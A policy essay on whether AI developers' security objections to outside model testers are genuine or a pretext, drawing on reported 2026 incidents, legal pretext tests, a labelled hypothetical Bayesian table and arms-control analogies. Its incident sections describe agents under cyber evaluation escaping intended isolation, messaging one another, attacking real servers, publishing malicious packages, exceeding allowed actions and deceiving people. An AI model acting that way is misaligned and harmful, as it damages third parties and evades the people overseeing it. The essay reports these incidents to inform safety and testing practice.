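Testing also creates new sensitive information. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results high for accidental exposure, because this material may include a model's known weaknesses and the methods for exploiting them. But those weaknesses existed before the test, and the developer can fix them only if somebody finds them.

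### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely restricted models of the time, and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model that same day and kept using it regularly.

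One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group used this person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the company had put the model. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

The environment belonged to one of Anthropic's outside vendors. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, adds that Anthropic said it had revoked the access. These accounts describe people using the model and mention no copying of weights.

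The reports don't establish whether the contractor tested models or did other work, so the case is weak evidence about testers in particular and better evidence about the risk that already exists. Anthropic had shared Mythos with a small group of companies that included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), and an unauthorized group got in through a vendor on the first day. An outside tester would have been one more organisation whose staff and logins could have given outsiders access in the same way. Anthropic could fairly cite the incident as a reason to limit the number of such organisations, but that reason would apply to vendors and business partners as much as to testers.

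### Models under test that attacked real systems

In each of the most serious incidents of 2026, people were measuring how well a model could hack, and the model attacked real computers outside the test. None of these incidents involved a thief.

OpenAI caused the largest of these incidents in its own tests, without an outside tester. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July, difficult hacking problems were given to agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet, but they exploited unknown flaws in shared software, got online and left messages for one another. Some then looked for answers on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and ended up running their own commands on dozens of its servers.

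The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI does not mention any theft of weights in its account, though it quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage.

OpenAI supervised this test badly even though it was in-house, which might seem easier to supervise than a test at another organisation. It learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand how important these findings were. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning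 but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular supplied the environment, and Anthropic wrote the instructions. These told the model that it had no internet access, but the model had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

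In the worst of these incidents, Claude extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic says Claude never copied itself out of the environment and these tests ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. But the earliest incident happened in April, and neither company noticed until Anthropic's review in late July.

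AISI's test was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could achieve with a model, so it let the agents download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI ran the environment itself and tested seven models over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, it found a total of 19 actions that went beyond what it had allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

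The most serious case was Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a software project, which failed because a human maintainer refused it. The agents did not break out of the sandbox, the environment isolating them from AISI's other systems, and AISI's account does not mention model weights. AISI's security staff noticed strange data transfers on 28 July, three days after the trouble began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. They were partly lucky, because the alert came from general network monitoring and AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. AISI also admits that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models grew more capable.

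OpenAI (2026) said in a 4 August statement about AISI's test that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token (a kind of digital key) that another company's agent had left in public. The incident does not appear to have revealed either developer's secrets to the other, but a tester that runs rival companies' models side by side can create contact between the models that neither company intended.

The same statement disclosed another incident at Irregular. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and because somebody had mistakenly left the test environment online, an OpenAI model broke into the site. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents in the same environment had involved other developers' models. A single mistake by a popular tester can therefore affect several developers at once, a risk that in-house testing does not carry.

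The two sets of runs suggest that the danger depends heavily on how a test is designed. Anthropic found trouble in about one run in 23,500, and AISI in about one in 12. These figures don't rank the two fairly, because they cover different models and tasks, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI had also misconfigured some of the instructions, so the model wrongly treated the problem as unsolvable within the rules. Those choices would add considerable risk whether an outside tester or a developer made them.

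AISI's test also had a benefit to weigh against its danger. It showed Mythos 5 deceiving real people without being told to, and AISI says it had never seen such behaviour so clearly outside a simulation. Companies with access to Mythos 5 were already using it without its hacking safeguards, so the risk existed whether or not AISI ran the test.

### New conditions for testers

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies high-risk tests and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The statement set no final rules, but the company planned to set expectations for how testers isolate and monitor models, protect login details, decide when to stop a test, and report incidents. OpenAI called independent testing important for understanding risks before release and did not propose to end outside testing.

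Anthropic went further and stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them under practices that it asked every such tester to accept. By default, testers should run these tests in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and check before each test that the sandbox is sealed. They should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems it may attack. They should also monitor every run live and end it if the model exceeds those limits.

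Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. It also admits that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", in its own security drive earlier in the year. This is a rare case of a developer halting outside testing because of a known security failure and then stating its conditions for resuming. Most of the conditions concern the environment around the model. The main drawback for testers is that tests without internet access are less realistic. Anthropic says it will work with testers who need a connection to see whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

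### Which objections have support?

No account of the 2026 incidents from the companies or AISI describes a tester stealing or leaking weights. Fear of theft is reasonable when a tester wants to keep a copy of the model, as the LLaMA leak showed. But it is a poor reason to refuse remote access unless the developer can explain how the weights would leave its machines.

The 2024 attack on commercial models gives some support to the trade-secret objection, but only for testers who receive more detailed outputs than customers do. A developer can address this risk by withholding log-probabilities while still allowing other tests. That would make it somewhat harder for the tester to detect rare behaviour, so the developer would need to show that protecting the secret matters more.

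This evidence has almost no bearing on the risk of espionage by a tester's government. The AISI incident was an accident and is not evidence of what a state might do with its access. A developer could sincerely fear espionage, and outsiders would have little public evidence to confirm or dismiss that fear.

The best-supported objection is that a dangerous model could be misused, although in these cases the testers were honest and the models did the damage. They harmed third parties, namely a platform, several organisations and the maintainers of public software. Concern for such victims is a good reason for a developer to insist on a secure test environment, and to pause hacking tests when a tester's environment has failed. But OpenAI's own tests did at least as much harm as any outsider's, so moving the work in-house is not a solution by itself. The danger comes from agents that can act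 on other computers. If a tester only asks a model about pathogens, or reads the developer's safety documents, there is no agent to escape, and these incidents give the developer no reason to refuse.

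## What do developers gain by keeping testers out?

A developer can fear a leak or an escaped agent and still have other reasons to keep testers out. Even if its models could not be stolen, refusing outside testing would help it launch on time and control what the public hears. It would also give regulators and plaintiffs less to use against the company and free its engineers for other work.

Critics who suspect a pretext start from these interests, and they can add that security is an unusually convenient reason to give because outsiders can rarely check it. Testers also have little incentive to complain. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, said in July 2026 that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers probably keep quiet about some unreasonable refusals.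 Theft of the weights is also such a weak objection to testers who only query a model remotely that a critic may fairly look for another motive.

This argument shows that developers have a motive and an easy excuse, but not that any developer has used the excuse. Some of these interests are much better documented than others.

### Launching on time

Some testers told Axios that they now got days with an unreleased model, down from weeks. They often had to share one connection with other testers, and its usage limits kept them from running large tests before the release. A few days is too short for AISI's deepest tests. Axios attributed the shorter access to the pace of AI development and the soaring cost of computing, while American developers were racing to release models. Commercial pressure explains the short windows better than fear of distillation does. Usage limits would slow down a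 tester who was secretly distilling the model, but developers choose these testers and can vet them.

A developer in a hurry gains more by allowing a rushed outside test than by refusing one. The test barely delays the launch, and the company can still tell customers that outsiders examined the model. Critics who count only outright refusals will miss this easier way to avoid scrutiny.

A developer could also protect its launch date by letting testers in sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. Testing at those stages would delay a launch only if it found something serious. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models during training and internal use (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat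 Embeds Good Evaluators*). So the wish to launch on time is a good explanation for giving testers only a few days, but a poor one for excluding them throughout a model's development.

### Deciding what testers may publish

OpenAI's contracts are the best evidence of this interest. The excerpts it released in 2025 require testers to get written approval for publications and to keep their own work and the terms of the agreement confidential. Read literally, this means a tester needs permission even to describe the conditions it worked under. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then newer models have usually replaced the one tested.

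Some of this control has a sound security purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies have long asked security researchers for the same delay, because attackers can exploit a published flaw that is still unrepaired. But the delay could also let a developer launch a model and receive favourable coverage before it has to deal with criticism, so we can't infer the developer's motive from the rule alone.

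The November agreements limited OpenAI's control. Apollo is to have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo may also tell readers how the cuts affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the arrangement.

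Transluce, a non-profit research lab, negotiated similar terms for a six-week pilot with OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company that mainly wanted to hide embarrassing results would be unlikely to accept these conditions.

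Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is harder to defend on security grounds. If Transluce found that such a model lied in one test out of twenty, publishing that figure would not help anyone steal the model, although rivals might learn something about OpenAI's progress. OpenAI could already protect real secrets through its right to request cuts, so the ban also protects the company's reputation.

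OpenAI has also passed up a good opportunity to hide bad news. It let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

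### Less evidence for regulators and litigants

In a letter to OpenAI published on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited METR's findings and described conduct that "could be considered a federal crime" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He also criticised the limits on METR's work, citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and allowed data on only a single week. METR confirms that its team concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July.

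Because OpenAI co-operated, Senator Blumenthal could attack it both for what the investigators found and for what they weren't allowed to see. His second complaint was that OpenAI had admitted the investigators on terms that were too narrow. Admitting nobody, as a cautious lawyer might now advise, would surely have made that complaint worse.

Anthropic took a similar risk. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access to the company. Three weeks later, METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to develop new models faster. The report led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Testers can therefore cause a developer political trouble even if nobody steals anything, and Anthropic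 must have known this when it let METR in.

The interest in avoiding lawsuits is more speculative. If a tester warns a developer about a danger and the developer launches anyway, a plaintiff can use the warning to argue that the company knew, which gives developers an incentive to avoid being warned. No developer is known to have refused a test because of this, but one that had would have good reason not to admit it.

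### Objections about cost and duplication

Developers have sometimes objected to testing without mentioning security. *TIME* reported that nine AI companies agreed in 2023 to let government institutes test their models before release, although the published summary of those talks recorded no specific promise. The following spring, *Politico* reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the British institute access to their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had not yet done so.

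Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told *Politico* that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said his company was working with the British institute on how governments might do it.

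Clegg was complaining about duplicated work, as companies that sell in many countries often do. Clark's remark is vaguer and could refer to several difficulties, but Anthropic had already said that its staff had to give METR's testing significant scientific and engineering support. Deeper testing takes more work and resources. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months of work by outsiders, and OpenAI must supply computing, tools and researchers who can explain its systems.

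This candour is evidence that Clegg's objection was not a pretext. People usually choose a pretext because it sounds better than the real reason. "This is too much trouble" sounds worse than "this would endanger national security", so a company looking for a pretext would be unlikely to choose Clegg's explanation. His objection could be selfish, or wrong about how much duplication there would be, and still be sincere. He may have had a further motive, such as fear of what the testers would find, but a critic would need separate evidence for that.

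The two statements also show that executives in 2024 felt able to resist testing without citing security, which makes it less likely that security was the industry's standard excuse at the time. They are weak evidence about later refusals, because by 2026 American officials were treating frontier models as a matter of national security, and a company that disliked testing because of its cost might have found security a more persuasive argument.

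### Researchers without an invitation

Most outside researchers buy an ordinary account and test the product that everyone else uses, without ever asking for an unreleased model. The risk that someone will steal the weights can't explain a developer's objection to these researchers.

Developers have nevertheless obstructed outside researchers. In July 2023 prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. In March 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside testing done in good faith. The companies' terms of service forbade much of this work, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tried it risked a ban or even a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open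 letter calling for change.

The academics proposed that developers offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise to protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already had comparable protection from company promises and from the US Justice Department.

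Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same authors, reported nearly a year later that the major developers still offered no comprehensive protection. It attributes this to companies' "fear of exposing flaws in their products". That is a plausible guess about motive, but restrictive terms of service are weak evidence for it, because a developer worried about misuse would write very similar ones. To the developer, a researcher who tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon looks just like a criminal doing the same thing. If companies exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research from these terms, criminals would claim it too.

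A developer with a real concern about misuse doesn't need to treat a researcher as a criminal after learning who the person is. Stanford HAI reports that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. A criminal would have no reason to tell the company how they got past its safeguards, so suspending people who do mostly reduces the number of reports. Of the barriers the authors describe, suspension best fits a wish to avoid embarrassment.

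Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both given selected organisations much deeper access. The access agreements don't protect a graduate student who finds a dangerous flaw while using a personal account and worries about losing the account.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

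Of the three safety team members OpenAI fired, only Korbak reports that the company gave contact with an outside evaluator as the reason. He had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he replied. Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

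Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the rules for the investigation were still changing during it, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had permission to read the executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni shared material with outsiders after removing sensitive details, and says he kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site that had published a story about one of OpenAI's models.

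Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Nobody disputes that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. The researchers concede in their account that Wang opened a message not meant for her and that Balesni passed material to people outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers had permission and why OpenAI reacted so harshly. Outsiders can't settle this because, as Forlini reports, OpenAI told *Fortune* of a pattern of misconduct but has not disclosed the specific reasons. The company has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

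Even if Korbak's account is entirely right, it would show OpenAI punishing an employee for being too open with a tester, rather than refusing a tester. That could still weaken testing, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less. Korbak and colleagues warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as "a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships".

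In November OpenAI announced new agreements with METR and the three other organisations in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so the researchers' fear that the partnership with METR would end was mistaken. Their fear of more limited access has some support. The access was narrower than the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR reported that Korbak told his followers on X that the promise had been "just an awkward overpromise", which the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. No public evidence connects the narrower terms to the dismissals.

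### What developers gain by letting testers in

Developers also have selfish reasons to welcome testers. The most important is that people tend to discount what a company says about its own product. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, a sceptic could take the warning for advertising. AISI published its own findings about the model six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded the institute, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A company that wants customers and governments to believe its safety claims has reason to let outsiders test them.

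The need for secrecy can even be a reason to admit testers. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. The more a developer has good reason to withhold, the more it needs somebody independent to vouch for what the public can't see. Anthropic also states both its security and its commercial reasons, which makes it hard to accuse the company of passing one off as the other.

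Testers can also catch mistakes. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, they found gaps that mattered to its decision about the model, and OpenAI changed how it ran the experiments. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. This is OpenAI's own account of a success, so it probably leaves out less flattering episodes, but companies don't usually invent gaps in their own work. Such advice can also be cheap. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, so OpenAI only has to cover costs such as computing, equipment and workspace.

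Keeping testers out also has a political downside. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A signatory that turned every evaluator away would break a public promise to the US government.

Together, these interests give developers more reason to limit testing than to refuse it. A developer that admits a few respected testers for a short time, and reviews what they publish, gets much of the credibility and some of the warnings while keeping cost and embarrassment down. Most developers' behaviour fits this description, but so would that of a company that sincerely feared leaks, which would also prefer a few trusted testers, short visits and a chance to remove secrets from their reports.

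Developers had the same interests in 2024, when they kept the British institute waiting, as in 2026, when they let METR and Apollo into their offices. Those interests alone can't explain why a company refused one tester and admitted another. To show that a developer refused a particular tester because of those interests, a critic needs evidence about that refusal, for example that the developer turned down an arrangement that would have removed the danger it cited.

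## How can a genuine security reason be told from a pretext?

Developers rarely explain their motives in full, so critics have to infer them from conduct. Judges face the same problem when an employer gives a respectable reason for rejecting an applicant but may have had another. Developers usually have no legal duty to admit outside testers, so the courts' rules don't bind them, but the courts' experience still helps to identify which conduct is evidence of motive.

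### How American courts look for a pretext

The usual method in employment cases comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court decision. McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then took part in a protest that illegally blocked the roads to its factory. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it turned him down, citing the protest.

Under the Court's method, Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the company wanted to fill, that it rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. Those facts rule out the most common explanations for a rejection, such as the lack of a vacancy. The company then had to give a legitimate reason for rejecting him. It did, and Green was entitled to a fair chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

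In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer accused of discrimination only had to explain its reasons clearly. A lower court had required it to prove those reasons and show that the people it hired were better qualified. Because a reason is so easy to give, a developer's statement that it refused a tester on security grounds is weak evidence of its motive. A clear explanation is still useful because outsiders can compare it with what the developer does. They can't do that if the developer says only "security" and names neither the danger nor the kind of access that would create it.

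Green could have proved pretext by showing that the company had kept or hired white employees who had done similar illegal things, according to Coffield Law's guide to the case, *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Green*. Such a comparison works only if both cases share the feature given as the reason. If a developer says it refused a tester because the tester's computers were insecure, it would suggest pretext if the developer had admitted another tester whose computers were just as insecure. Admitting a tester with excellent security would not, because the stated reason already explains the different treatment.

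American courts have since also inferred pretext from shifting reasons and departures from normal procedure. Someone who invents a reason afterwards may have to replace it when new facts contradict it, whereas an honest decision-maker can usually repeat the original one. But reasons can also change innocently: a developer that worried mainly about trade secrets in June 2026 could sincerely have added a worry about agents escaping in August, after that summer's accidents. Departures from procedure are even harder for outsiders to detect, because they seldom know who normally decides on a developer's access requests. Journalists and rejected testers also can't order a company to hand over its emails, as a court can.

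### Security claims in trade law

Trade disputes are closer to the AI case, because governments sometimes cite national security to defend a trade barrier. For most other defences, such as public health, World Trade Organization (WTO) panels ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available and would have protected the public just as well. A government that ignored an easy alternative may have wanted the barrier for its own sake. Similarly, if a developer fears theft of its weights and remote access would remove that danger, it needs another reason to refuse remote access.

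WTO panels are more lenient about security. In April 2019, a panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. This was the first decision to discuss the security exception in the main trade treaty, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. The panel found that relations between the two countries had amounted to an emergency since 2014. It also held that a government must invoke the exception in good faith and, in a passage reproduced in Global Trade Relations' *Russia*, that it may not treat any concern it likes as an "essential security interest".

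The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) calls the good-faith test a "relatively lax standard". It explains that the panel required only that the restrictions be a minimally plausible way to protect the interests Russia had named. The panel left Russia to judge whether the restrictions were necessary, so it did not consider less restrictive measures, and Russia won.

A later economic analysis, *Separating the Political from the Economic*, finds "obvious economic motivations" behind the restrictions and argues that these cast doubt on Russia's good faith. If that is right, the panel's plausibility test was poorly suited to detecting a pretext, because a barrier that a government wants for commercial reasons can also be a plausible response to an emergency. The test excludes absurd claims but not most pretexts. A developer who says that a tester might lose a copy of the weights would pass easily, whatever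 its real motive. The question about less restrictive measures is stricter, since a developer with a plausible reason could still fail it.

### Turning signs into probabilities

Judges and juries mostly weigh such signs by intuition. Probability theory supplies a stricter rule: an observation favours one explanation over another only if it is likelier under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the observation should change the odds:

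odds of pretext afterwards = odds of pretext before × P(observation if pretext) ÷ P(observation if genuine)

A developer that refuses outside testing will almost certainly cite security whether it is sincere or wants an excuse, so the statement barely changes the odds that it is sincere. Proof that the danger is real barely changes them either, because a developer that wants an excuse can also point to a real danger.

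This example and its numbers are invented. A developer refuses to let an allied country's testing institute examine its new model, even remotely, and says it fears theft. It has let in its own government's testers, and a rival developer has let in the same institute. The table gives the chance of each observation under three explanations. The explanation in the last column is that the developer's government told it to refuse.

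| Observation | If genuine | If pretext | If the government instructed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses remote access | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| It admits a domestic tester but not an allied one | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A rival admits the same tester | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three, multiplied together | 0.03 | 0.168 | 0.243 |

A developer that feared theft would probably accept remote access, while one avoiding scrutiny would probably refuse it. If the chance of refusal is 20 per cent for the first and 70 per cent for the second, a refusal is 3.5 times as likely when the security objection is a pretext. If these are the only two explanations and they start out equally likely, a refusal raises the probability of pretext from 50 to 78 per cent.

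The unequal treatment of the two governments then lowers the probability of pretext slightly, to 74 per cent, although a critic would probably have counted the exclusion of an ally as evidence of bad faith. A developer that fears foreign espionage has a reason to distinguish between the two, whereas one that fears embarrassing results would prefer to exclude both. The rival's decision doubles the odds of pretext again, because it suggests that a company with similar secrets found the tester safe enough. The final odds are 0.168 to 0.03, or 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 85 per cent.

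If the government's instruction has the same starting probability as the other two explanations, the total becomes 0.03 + 0.168 + 0.243 = 0.441. Pretext accounts for 0.168 of that, or about 38 per cent. The instruction is now the most likely explanation, at 55 per cent, and a genuine fear has about 7 per cent. Pretext is still 5.6 times as likely as a genuine fear. The critic mistakenly treated evidence against a genuine fear as evidence for pretext, as though nothing else could explain the refusal. American officials reportedly made a request of this kind in 2026, so any real calculation should include the third explanation.

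Equal starting probabilities are only a convenience. If the instruction starts at 10 per cent and the other two explanations share the rest equally, the probability of a pretext ends at 67 per cent. A critic who is sure that a government said nothing can give the instruction a low starting probability, but should say so, because the conclusion depends heavily on it.

### Evidence that overlaps and motives that mix

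Multiplying the numbers in each column assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation. For instance, if the objection is genuine, knowing that the developer refused remote access must not change the chance that its rival admitted the tester.

That assumption is often false. A developer with an unusually strict head of security might sincerely refuse remote access, and the same strictness would make it more likely that a more relaxed rival says yes. If the chance that the rival says yes rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for such a developer, it matches the chance under pretext, and the rival's decision no longer helps to distinguish a genuine fear from a pretext. Between those two explanations, the probability of pretext then stays at 74 per cent instead of rising to 85. Several news stories about one refusal likewise count as one piece of evidence. A critic who collects only refusals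 will also exaggerate the case against a developer that quietly admits most of the testers who ask.

The calculation should also include mixed motives. If a developer who fears both theft and bad publicity is assumed to behave halfway between the genuine and pretextual cases, the chance of each observation is 0.45, and the chance of all three is about 0.091. If the four explanations start out equally likely, their final probabilities are 46 per cent for the instruction, 32 for pretext, 17 for mixed motives and 6 for a genuine fear.

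A better way to study mixed motives is to ask what would happen if one of them disappeared. If a secure arrangement removes the risk of theft and the developer then lets the tester in, it wouldn't have refused without the fear of theft. If it still refuses, some other reason was enough for it to refuse. The fear may still have been sincere, because a company can have two sincere reasons, each strong enough alone. But the tester's security wasn't the only obstacle, and the developer should have admitted that.

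All of these numbers are estimates. Two reasonable people could fill in the table differently, and the decimals make the result look more exact than it is. The table is still useful because a critic has to estimate how an honest developer would behave before calling this one dishonest. People often skip that step or get it badly wrong.

### Why an honest party may refuse inspection

A country that is keeping an arms agreement may still have a genuine security reason to refuse inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that inspection can reveal whether a country is complying, but it can also reveal how to defeat that country in a war.

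Their model has two governments. B might secretly build new weapons, and A wants assurance that it won't. In each period, an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which rises with the thoroughness of inspection. An agreement can deter B from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. G is what B would gain from having the new weapons compared with being caught, and δ discounts the future. S is the value the agreement creates by letting both sides avoid arming or fighting, and it is also the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if A discovers its cheating, either because the weapons appear (probability λ) or because A detects a failed attempt (probability τ(1 − λ)). Stricter inspection increases the left-hand side, so for any given temptation,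 some minimum level of inspection will deter B.

There is also a maximum amount of inspection that B can safely accept. The more inspectors see of B's bases and factories, the better A would do in a war, and at some point A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose A needs a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but B is safe only while that chance stays below 50 per cent. B will refuse adequate inspection even if it intends to comply. If a new inspection method raises B's safe limit to 80 per cent, any level from 70 to 80 per cent would satisfy both sides.

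Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful in a war, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The chance of an agreement therefore depends on which other secrets lie close to what inspectors want to see. For example, a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check safely than a ban on turning it into weapons, because enrichment plants are large and few, while weapons work could take place at many military bases.

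In AI testing, the secrets an outside tester could see depend on how deep the tester's access is. The problem is harder for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how governments want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. A frontier model is an extreme case because the same weights are both the commercial product and the source of the danger.

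The analogy is limited because Coe and Vaynman assume the inspector is a potential enemy, which most AI testers are not. Their argument fits a foreign government's institute better than a small non-profit organisation that would lose all its work if it leaked what it learned. It also addresses only whether an honest party could have a reason to refuse, and a dishonest party can give the same reason.

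### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Because Iraq obstructed some of them, senior American officials mistakenly assumed that it was still hiding weapons, with terrible results. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

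Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his life and his regime. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to co-ordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also Saddam's homes. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

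Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. That pattern couldn't distinguish a regime protecting its leader from one hiding weapons, because both would have chosen the same sites. Recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured later, are much better evidence. In them, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American officials greatly underestimated how likely a government without active weapons programmes was to obstruct inspectors. Some intelligence analysts suggested at the time that Iraq might be doing so to protect the regime. The officials' suspicion was still understandable, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the war, and inspectors learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Past deception is a good reason to start with higher odds of concealment, but it doesn't make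 an ambiguous observation stronger evidence.

### Missiles and the American retreat of 1987

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union called inspection of its territory a cover for spying. But under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 it accepted inspection in Antarctica, where its military secrets weren't at risk. A government that disliked inspection in principle would have been more likely to refuse there too, so the Soviet objection seems to have been about what inspectors would see at home.

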